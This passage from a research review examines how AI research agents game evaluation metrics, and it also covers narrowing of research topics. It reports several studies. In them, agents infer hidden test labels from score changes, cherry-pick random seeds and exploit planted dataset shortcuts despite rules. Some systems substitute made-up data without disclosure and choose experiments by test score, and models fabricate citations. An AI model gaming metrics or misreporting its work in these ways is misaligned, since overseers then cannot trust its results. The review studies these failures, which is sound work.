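Agents also inferred some of the hidden labels by changing their answer to one test question at a time and comparing the scores. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In a test of 2,000 questions with a 20-point accuracy gap between the teacher and the ceiling, five extra correct answers would raise the PGR by only about 0.01. Using the same method on hundreds of questions could inflate it much more.

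In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues and by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, agents could search for a long time without much overfitting if they never saw the labels or calculated their own scores. Wen and colleagues' experiment also met both conditions, but its agents could see the test questions, choose an answer to each one, and get an exact score back, which was enough to leak the labels.

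Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit they considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. This makes sense for the dataset shortcuts, because an agent can find those by studying the data and needs only one submission to benefit from them. Picking seeds takes more submissions, but a few dozen would be enough. A limit of ten makes picking seeds difficult, but it also means an honest search gets very little feedback.

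In a comment on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about similar experiments at Arcadia Impact, one user describes an agent picking seeds under a tight submission limit. The user gave a Claude model 20 submissions and told it that only its score on a hidden test set mattered. Its last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different seeds. This is a single anecdote, but *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the follow-up to Anthropic's study, also found that two thirds of confirmed cheating consisted of rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score.

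Anthropic says the team detected the hacks in the April study and disqualified those entries. None of the authors had predicted the hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Testing on different data would not have been enough to catch them. The mathematics and coding tasks each had a second set of test questions. The mathematics questions came from a different source, and the coding questions were harder problems from the same collection. Methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on these questions, presumably because the new questions shared those patterns, such as the most common answer being the right one. A person therefore has to inspect how a method works as well as its score, as Anthropic recommends.

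### Which Goodhart effects were at work

The failures cover all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's types, although the last row of the table is debatable.

| What happened | Why the score was misleading | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|
| Agents kept the best of many random seeds | Part of the winner's score was luck | Regressional |
| Agents used the most common answer, grouped code by its author, or ran the code | The score rose without any better use of the teacher's labels | Causal |
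| Agents inferred test labels from changes in the score | The score itself revealed the answers | Adversarial |
| Methods that did well on small models and chat data failed elsewhere | The methods depended on features that the new setting lacked | Extremal |

The dataset shortcuts resemble Gao and colleagues' example of a causal failure. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to favor length. Optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, PGR goes up when a student learns well from a weak teacher, but an agent can also raise it without solving the original problem.

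Inferring the labels is adversarial because the agent uses the scoring system against its purpose. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, since it could find the same trick by trying whatever raises its score.

The failures on code and in production fit the extremal type if the search pushed the agents toward methods that depended unusually heavily on one pair of models. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are hard to anticipate because a system's behavior can change sharply as it is scaled up. But an unoptimized method might also have failed on Claude Sonnet 4, and then the cause would be the change of setting, not the search. Running the human-tuned methods on the same production data would help distinguish between these explanations.

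### Why evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can test hundreds of ideas for $22 an hour, the harder task is designing a measure they can optimize without overfitting. Wen and colleagues suggest letting agents search on several datasets and domains at once, then testing their methods on new ones.

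Anthropic adds that running many experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. That is plausible when each attempt gets a fast and trustworthy score, but more attempts also give the agents more chances to find any flaws in the score, as they did here.

People picked the problem and the two models for the study, built and repaired the datasets, and threw out the entries that involved cheating. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leaves out this work when he describes choosing the research directions as the only meaningful role that people played. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say that judging whether agents are Goodharting a metric is among the most important tasks that people still do at this stage of automation. They expect agents to design their own metrics eventually, and warn that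 a flaw in such a metric would spread to all the research that optimizes for it.

The Arcadia Impact experiments offer some contrary evidence. In one, agents had to train a hidden behavior into a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then built harder tests and used those to improve their methods. The researchers considered this by far their most successful experiment, and a second run went much the same way. They think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could not raise their score any further. This is encouraging, but it is only one task, and the researchers struggled to verify the agents' work because the agents' descriptions of it became increasingly hard to understand.

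Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training partly because success could help with problems that have no clear score. If a method lets a weak teacher train a strong model in many domains, developers could use it, for example, to train agents to judge research proposals from imperfect human ratings. But it is hard to know whether this has worked. Wen and colleagues had the true labels for the coding task, so they could see that their second method had failed on it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that there is no direct way to measure whether a method has carried over to tasks people cannot reliably evaluate.

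## Shortcuts and overstated claims in the work of research agents

Anthropic's team had not predicted its agents' shortcuts and had to find them by inspecting the methods. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) instead planted a known shortcut in each *BAITBENCH* task to count how often agents used it. Other researchers have audited complete research systems or asked experts to grade agents' papers. The studies report different rates of cheating, partly because their definitions of cheating differ.

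### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

In BaitBench, an agent gets a table of data and must write a program that predicts one of its columns. The agent can check its score on a public test set any number of times. The researchers then score the final program on a held-out set that lacks a shortcut present in the public one. A program that has learned the real pattern should do about equally well on both, so a large gap suggests that it relied on the shortcut.

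In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

y = signal + entity offset + noise.

A program can learn the signal from the other columns, but the offset is an arbitrary number that all rows of an entity share. Every entity in the public test set also has four rows in the training data, so a program can look up that entity's past values. The held-out set contains only new entities.

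The signal and the offset each make up about 40% of the variance of y, and noise makes up the rest. If we scale y to a variance of 1, a program that learns the signal perfectly still has a typical error of √0.6, or 0.77. A program that predicts the average of an entity's four training values has a typical error of √0.25, or 0.5, because the only variance left is the noise in the new row plus a quarter as much in the average.

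| Method | Error on public test | Error on held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the signal | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Look up the entity | 0.50 | 1.00 (can only guess the average) |

Another task has near-copies of each test row hidden in its training data. In the last task, the labels are set by coin flips, so an agent can reliably score above 50% only by fitting the public test labels.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. In half the runs, they added a rule that a gain did not count as a success if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates, entity overlap or a similar shortcut. Two AI judges then examined the code and both scores.

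| Agent's model | Reward hacking without the rule | Reward hacking with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule cut the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that drop. DeepSeek's rate rose, but the increase could be due to chance. Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

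The rule had more effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared matched runs in which an agent used the shortcut both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of reports presenting the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share questioning its validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. The agents still submitted the shortcut, and asking them to label each experiment as valid or invalid did not help either.

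Without the rule, it is debatable whether looking up an entity is cheating. A shop that wants to predict what its existing customers will buy should use their past purchases, and nobody had told the agents to expect new entities. The 54.0% rate under an explicit rule is therefore more worrying than the 60.2% rate without one. Even the 54.0% rate does not measure intent, because the judges also counted programs that developed a large gap through ordinary optimization.

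The rate also depended on whether an honest solution was available. It was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. Across all three tasks, it fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. In the smallest version of the entity task, the training data describe only 20 entities with 50 features each, which is too few to learn the signal well, so an agent that had to keep improving its score had few ways to do so except the shortcut.

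The judges saw the gap before they decided, so the gap is not independent evidence for their verdicts. A third AI judge, from a different developer than any of the agents, put the overall rate at 59.5%, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. Human labels matched each original judge on 19 of 25 cases, but the researchers had chosen those cases for their difficulty.

### How complete research systems choose what to report

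Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for similar problems in Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, two systems that turn a research task into a finished paper. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes. The underlying models could not have seen this task in training.

In a test of whether the systems favored easy benchmarks, each had to choose four of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty and had meaningless names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order changed every time. The AI Scientist made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Choosing easy datasets would make its absolute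 scores look good, but high previous scores also leave less room for a gain over the baselines.

To detect data leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that had not seen those labels could not reliably score above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist reported 97% to 100% in four of 20 runs. It had achieved these scores by replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, not by using the test labels. Its papers did not always mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed substitutions in two runs.

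To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one gave a worse score. A system that chose measures to improve its apparent results would report only the better score. With one measure listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse score. With the order reversed, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs and only the one with the better score in the other three. The AI Scientist often used other measures instead. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse, and three runs are too few to overturn that conclusion.

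Luo and colleagues found much clearer evidence of selection after the fact. Both systems use a language model to decide which experiments to develop further, and this model has access to test results. The researchers gave it sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores and let it choose again.

| System and test scores | Chose the best on training and validation | Chose the worst on training and validation |
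|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| AI Scientist, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

The systems were therefore choosing partly by test score and then reporting the same score as if it were a fresh measurement. This is a regressional Goodhart effect, because the winner's score includes some luck. It can happen without any agent breaking a rule, and here the developers caused it by showing the test results to the part of the system that makes the choice.

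A reader of the finished paper would be unlikely to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify papers with these four problems, some of which they had inserted themselves. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it also flagged 30% of the sound papers. If 10 of every 100 papers had a problem, the model would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag 27.

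### Agents that dropped their more marketable claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about agents' honesty but a less favorable one about their research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of a language model's personas, and the other was about how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble its training data.

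The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each project. They did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing rented computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline and asked for a clearer rewrite. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

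After reading the logs and code, Kirgis and colleagues reported no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results when experiments failed. Helper agents misreported or made up results five times, but the main agent caught every case. In a survey beforehand, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick its results.

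But the agents also gave up on ideas too easily, abandoning their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In the project on changing data, the agent's paper overstated its evidence for a negative result. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

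Some of the collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, and a thorough account of what did not work satisfied that requirement. The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and they responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

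The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. Their repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol again reported a negative result and had many of the same weaknesses.

### Why the findings differ

BaitBench puts a shortcut in every task, so its rates measure what agents do when a shortcut is available, not how often ordinary research offers one. The agents in the case studies may have had few shortcuts available, since they had no answer key to exploit and no single score they could raise with a trick.

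Preliminary experiments by Prasad and colleagues also suggest that whether agents cheat depends on the task. They ran several agents on autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model, and saw no clear cheating even when they put the agents under pressure. They also tested agents on PostTrainBench, which asks them to improve an existing model's score on a benchmark. When the researchers removed its rules against specific cheats, agents cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test set. The researchers attributed the autoresearch result to the project's clear instructions and strict experimental routine. However, BaitBench uses much the same instructions and routine, so these are not enough to prevent cheating when the data contain an easy shortcut.

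Agents also hack rewards in open-ended work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on task-specific ones.

The type of reward may explain more. BaitBench tells agents to get the best score they can and never stop, and it gives them a numerical score for every attempt. The agents in the case studies received written criticism, often for claiming more than they had shown. Weakening a claim is an easy way to answer that criticism, so their caution may also have been a response to the reward. We could test this by giving the same agents reviewers who favor bold results.

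The definitions also differ. In 59.3% of the BaitBench runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its validity in its report. Kirgis and colleagues might not have counted these runs, because the agent did not hide how it got the misleading score.

The case studies rest on very few runs. If agents misreported their results in 30% of such projects, three projects in a row would still be free of misrepresentation about a third of the time. The studies are therefore compatible. Agents often exploit a flaw that raises their score, but can also report failures honestly when they have no such flaw to exploit.

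### Fabricated references

References are easier to check than experiments, because a cited work either exists or does not. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 fabricated references in 51 of them (about 1%), according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. One paper contained 15 of these references. GPTZero was using the analysis to promote a citation-checking product, so it had a commercial reason to find many. But anyone can look up the references, and some are obviously fake, such as one that lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith".

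Each of these papers had at least three reviewers. If reviewers rarely look up references, a fake one makes a paper look as well supported as a real one does. The people or AI judges who rate a model's answers during training may not check references either, in which case training could reward fabrication. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*

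Naboulsi compared 12 versions of open language models from three families. Each family had a base model and versions from three stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Every version answered 900 questions about law, medicine and other academic research under four sets of instructions. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference.

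| Models | No mention of citations | Asked for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Post-trained models had a rate of about 45% when asked for a longer answer with no mention of citations, so length explains only part of the increase. Before post-training, the models rarely cited anything, so their low rates of fake references are not evidence of honesty. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when he asked for citations.

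Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, meaning real works that a model is unlikely to remember. Fabrication rose steeply for these, but no more than for well-known works. Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, when a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage does not optimize a reward, so the result is at least as consistent with imitation as with reward hacking.

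In another experiment, Naboulsi built a simple judge that compared answers using only surface features of their references, such as number and format. It chose the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs, but this preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of references. A reward that counts references without checking them would therefore favor the models that fabricate more.

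Naboulsi used databases and an AI judge with web search to decide which references were real. In a sample he checked by hand, about 22% of the references labeled as fabricated were real, and the system missed a similar share of the fakes. His answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two references whether or not it can produce real ones. Separating the explanations would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changes with it.

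Research agents do not always read the sources they cite. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cited a chapter of a causal inference textbook while building a benchmark. The file it had saved as the chapter was the home page of Harvard's school of public health. An AI judge caught the error by checking the file.

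## Whether optimized research narrows to fewer topics

Even if every paper is honest and sound, a group of researchers can learn less than it should if too many of them work on the same few questions. A large 2026 study in *Nature* found such narrowing among scientists who use AI, and Anthropic measured it among research agents. The evidence is mixed on how far the narrowing goes and whether it does harm.

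### How a shared score narrows a group's choices

When everyone sees the same leaderboard, adjusting the leading method is usually a safer way to gain a few points than trying something new. Citations have a similar effect, since they are easier to get in crowded topics.

Suppose ten researchers can choose among ten equally important questions. A paper on any of the first nine gets an average of 10 citations. A paper on the tenth question, which is popular, gets an average of 12, plus one from each other researcher working on it. Each researcher has an independent 50% chance of answering the question they choose. At first each researcher takes a different question, then some move to the popular one.

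| Researchers on the popular question | Citations for each of them | Total citations | Questions covered | Expected questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 102 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 15 | 120 | 7 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 18 | 156 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 21 | 210 | 1 | 1.0 |

Each researcher who moves gains at least three citations. By the end, total citations have doubled, but the group can expect to answer one question instead of five. Putting all ten researchers on the popular question would produce more value than the original arrangement only if that question mattered about nine times as much as each of the others. In practice, joining a crowded question is less attractive than this, because the first team to answer it tends to get most of the credit.

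Reinforcement learning can cause similar concentration within a single model. If training only maximizes the average reward, the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring kind of idea every time, however small its lead. A KL penalty softens this by keeping the model close to its original behavior. With a penalty of strength β, the best probability for an idea y is proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

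where p₀(y) is its probability before training and r(y) is its reward. Suppose a model writes about four topics equally often, and a judge gives 0.6 to ideas on one topic and 0.5 to all the others. With β = 0.05, the favored topic's share rises from 25% to 71%. With β = 0.025, it rises to 95%.

The citation-trained generators are partly protected against narrowing to fewer topics, because each starts from a paper or goal it is given. But Tong and colleagues used recent, highly cited papers as starting points, which favors topics that are already popular.

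Narrowing can also make mistakes harder to notice. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns of "scientific monocultures", in which a few methods and questions dominate and science becomes more vulnerable to errors.

### What 41 million papers show about scientists who use AI

The *Nature* study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), concerns scientists who use AI as a tool, not AI agents that do research. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

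The researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognize papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. On a sample labeled by experts, it had an F1 score of 0.875. (F1 combines the share of AI papers found with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) The definition of AI is broad. The most common methods include neural networks but also principal component analysis, a much older statistical technique.

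Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior researchers who used AI also led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

Much of this gap probably reflects who uses AI. For their career analysis, Hao and colleagues counted any scientist who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as a user, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance.

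In a fairer comparison in the study's supplement, Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who began using AI in their third year with 1,926 who had similar early citation counts but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24.45% more citations annually. In a similar comparison based on early output, AI users published 9.61% more papers. These advantages are much smaller, and even they may not be due to AI, because scientists with similar early records can still differ in ambition, funding or choice of topic. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

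To measure the range of topics, they used another language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field they repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers. For each sample they calculated the "knowledge extent", the distance from the sample's center c to its farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖.

The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Knowledge extent is a distance that a single outlying paper can determine, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which uses the whole distribution.

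### Why AI papers might cluster

The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in AI papers with the range in other papers. The abstract describes this result as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but the figure does not compare science before and after AI. The total range shrinks only if AI papers replace work that would have been more varied, not if scientists write them in addition to their other work.

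Papers that share a method may look alike because they share vocabulary. Papers using electron microscopes might cluster for this reason, but that wouldn't show that microscopes narrow science. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with nanotechnology papers on citations. Comparing them on knowledge extent too would help show whether AI is unusual.

In the study, AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023 onward. AI use was almost unrelated to how many citations a topic's other papers received, or to funders' priorities. This suggests that AI users choose topics where AI has data to work with rather than highly cited topics. Counting words such as "dataset" is a crude way to measure how much data a topic has, but the narrowing persisted among topics with similar counts.

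Citations could still encourage the narrowing, because AI papers received 98.7% more citations per year than other papers. Rewarding an agent for citations could therefore push it toward questions that suit AI. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) also found a citation advantage for AI-based research in a collection of 227 million works, and called it unwarranted. AI-based work was concentrated in fewer topics. It was also more likely to be retracted, except in some physical science and engineering fields.

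Hao and colleagues call this pattern "collective hill-climbing", in which many researchers improve solutions to known problems instead of finding new problems. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. If the researchers are unaware of each other's work, some may be duplicating it.

But Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) notes that the contraction need not be bad, and Hao and colleagues agree that overlapping work can help replication and produce practical solutions sooner. They also found almost no correlation between a subfield's breadth and its average citations or disruption score, a citation-based measure of novelty. They take this as reassurance that breadth does no harm, but it is weak evidence both for that and for the claim that breadth helps.

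### Whether whole fields have narrowed

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked entire fields over time in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They analyzed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much the terminology of each pair of papers differed, from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap).

Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before language models became widely available in late 2022 and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's growing focus on subjects such as deep learning.

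Formatting changes explain much of the apparent sharp fall in diversity in the health and life sciences after 2022. The fall was consistent with the monoculture theory, but journals had adopted standard statements about licensing, software and authors' contributions, which made papers on unrelated subjects look more alike. After the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, the trend was much closer to flat. Standard wording could easily distort other text-based measures of narrowing in the same way.

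Bekkerman and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues. If a tenth of a field's papers used AI, only 1% of randomly chosen pairs would consist of two AI papers, so the average similarity between pairs would barely change even if AI papers were very similar to one another. Bekkerman and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence against a large effect on science as a whole than against clustering among AI users.

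Papers that use AI can be more novel individually while covering fewer topics as a group. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI use was associated with higher scores on two measures of novelty and with more citations, although the results depended heavily on how researchers used AI. The effect on topic choice may change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Gans in which weak or moderately capable AI draws scientists toward familiar problems by making them easier to work on, while sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel research.

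### How diverse the agents' ideas were

Research agents leave a record of everything they try, so researchers can study their failed ideas as well as the ones that reach publication. In both of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, a language model sorted the agents' ideas into families of methods. The researchers then calculated the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i. Entropy is 0 bits if every idea belongs to one family and 3 bits if the ideas are spread evenly over eight.

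In the April experiment on weak-to-strong training, Wen and colleagues used eleven families of methods. Agents without assigned directions quickly concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. These agents also ended with lower scores. Assigning directions prevented this narrowing and made scores rise faster.

This is suggestive evidence that diversity helps, but each condition had only one team of nine agents. The assigned directions may also have contained good ideas, which could have raised scores even without making the search more varied.

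In preliminary tests, the team had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, but the pool was again skewed toward self-training. More sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Agents working from the pool also did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

In the August experiment, agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in language models, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Chen and colleagues found that diversity stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while scores kept rising. On most faults, the agents settled on one approach partway through. In the sycophancy runs, for example, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known earlier paper. On two faults, however, the agents switched approaches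 when another began to score better.

The best score so far tends to rise fastest early in any search, so the timing of gains is not evidence that early diversity caused them. Chen and colleagues report that scores reached about 80% of their final level in the first quarter of a run, and they describe this exploratory phase as the productive part. An agent that drew 150 methods at random, with scores normally distributed around zero, would also reach about 80% of its expected final best in the first quarter.

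### Why assigned directions helped in only one experiment

Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether different starting points keep agents' ideas from converging. The agents' task was to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Each team of five agents received either no human ideas, one to share, or five different ones. The researchers ran each version seven times.

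The five different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about the entropy if ten of the last eleven methods came from one family. The teams with no human idea finished with the highest average score, but the differences were within the noise.

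These results seem to conflict with April's because the two experiments changed different things. In April, the assigned directions kept the agents working on different ideas. In August, the agents could abandon their starting ideas, and the groups soon became equally narrow. The August test shows that a varied start is not enough to sustain variety, but it does not show whether lasting variety would have raised scores.

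The tasks may also differ in how much diversity helps. Jailbreaks have a large research literature, and the August agents began by surveying it. When a known approach already works well, refining it may be better than looking for alternatives. Human researchers can converge too. For the fault of deception, the best human idea and the best agent method had the same core mechanism. Fewer methods had already succeeded at weak-to-strong training on chat data, so the April agents may have had more to gain from trying different approaches.

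Agents can also score well and still miss valuable research. If one approach scores well but three others would have taught researchers more about why a fault occurs, the score gives agents no reason to try those three. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may need diversity more than research taste, but they define taste by final results, which leaves out the value of understanding why a fault occurs.

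### Filtering for novelty

Developers can also reward novelty directly. In two further August runs, on sycophancy and on power seeking, agents could train a method only if an AI judge with web search scored it above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it was given earlier research. Agents whose methods were rejected could try again without limit.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the best method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
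| Novelty of the best method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with filter | Higher | About the same |
| Safety in separate simulated conversations | Worse | Much better |

Without the filter, the agents' best methods were rated about as novel as the human ideas. The filter raised the ratings considerably, but some increase was almost guaranteed, since only methods that a similar judge had rated highly could enter the search. Unlimited resubmissions also let agents search for descriptions that the judge would rate as novel, so the novelty rating is another proxy that agents can optimize.

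The benchmark scores suggest that agents can depart from the most obvious approach without scoring much lower. However, we cannot tell whether novel methods generalize better, because there is only one filtered run per fault and the simulated conversations gave opposite results.

The filter also does not require agents to differ from one another. The judge compares each method with published research, so five agents could all pass with the same surprising idea. To keep the agents' ideas varied, developers would need to compare each proposal with what the other agents are already trying.

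## Better trained models as the measure of automated research

A research agent that works on AI seems to have a better target than citations or reviewer scores. If it proposes a new training method, its developers can train a model with it and test whether the model is better. An invented result or a well-written paper about a method that does not work would fail this test.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) chose to study post-training in *PostTrainBench* partly because standard tests can measure the improvement directly, which they say makes the task well defined. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that progress in AI rarely depends on sudden insight, since major new ideas arrive years apart and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, an agent that can only raise a score could still do much of the work of AI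 research.

Prasad and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that a single metric gives agents ideal conditions for reward hacking and that current models struggle with reward hacking most when the task is AI research. Developers also have to define "better" by choosing a test, because nobody can measure a model's capability in general. Tests close to the training process are fast and precise but measure little of what a model can do for people, while tests close to real use are slow and hard to interpret.

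### Validation loss on a fixed budget

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, often in bits per byte. A model that gives every correct byte a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per byte.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch around this measure. His announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, describes an agent that repeatedly edits about 630 lines of training code to lower the loss, testing each version in a training run of exactly five minutes. The blogger adlrocha estimates in *Auto-research* that this allows about a hundred experiments a night.

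Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. He then applied all 20 to a larger, though still fairly small, model, which sped up its training by 11%. This is good evidence that the improvements as a group weren't specific to the first model. But each change contributed only about half a percent on average, so a few could have been useless without anyone noticing.

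An agent can lower this loss in several ways without making the model more capable. It can keep a lucky random seed, or fit the code to one machine, because a program that runs faster on a particular GPU processes more text in five minutes. Some changes will still help a model learn on any hardware, so adlrocha's conclusion that results do not transfer between machines is probably too strong. The loss also counts every byte equally, so a model can lower it by predicting the standard wording of web pages a little better.

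The NanoGPT speedrun instead fixes the validation loss, and competitors train a small language model to reach it in as little time as possible. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark based on the speedrun, in which the best agents, even when given hints, recovered 46% of the speed-up that people had achieved. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a low-budget version among five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

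### Whether small gains last at scale

Agents search on small models because these train quickly enough to allow many attempts. On one machine, a hundred five-minute runs fit into a night, while a hundred week-long runs would take almost two years. But short runs may favor methods that learn quickly at first and then stall.

Suppose the loss after t minutes of training is

Method A: 0.80 + 0.40 × t^(−0.3)

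Method B: 0.88 + 0.25 × t^(−0.3)

The first number in each formula is the loss that the method approaches in a very long run.

| Training time | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 1 hour | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1 week | 0.83 | 0.90 |

An agent that tests both methods for five minutes will keep B, although A is better in any run longer than about eight minutes. More five-minute runs would only make the agent more confident in the wrong choice.

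There is little evidence on how often this happens. Karpathy's changes still helped on a larger model, but one method from Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment made no measurable difference in production. Frontier models use far more computing power than either of Karpathy's models, so we can infer little from his result about whether the same changes would help them.

### Benchmark scores after post-training

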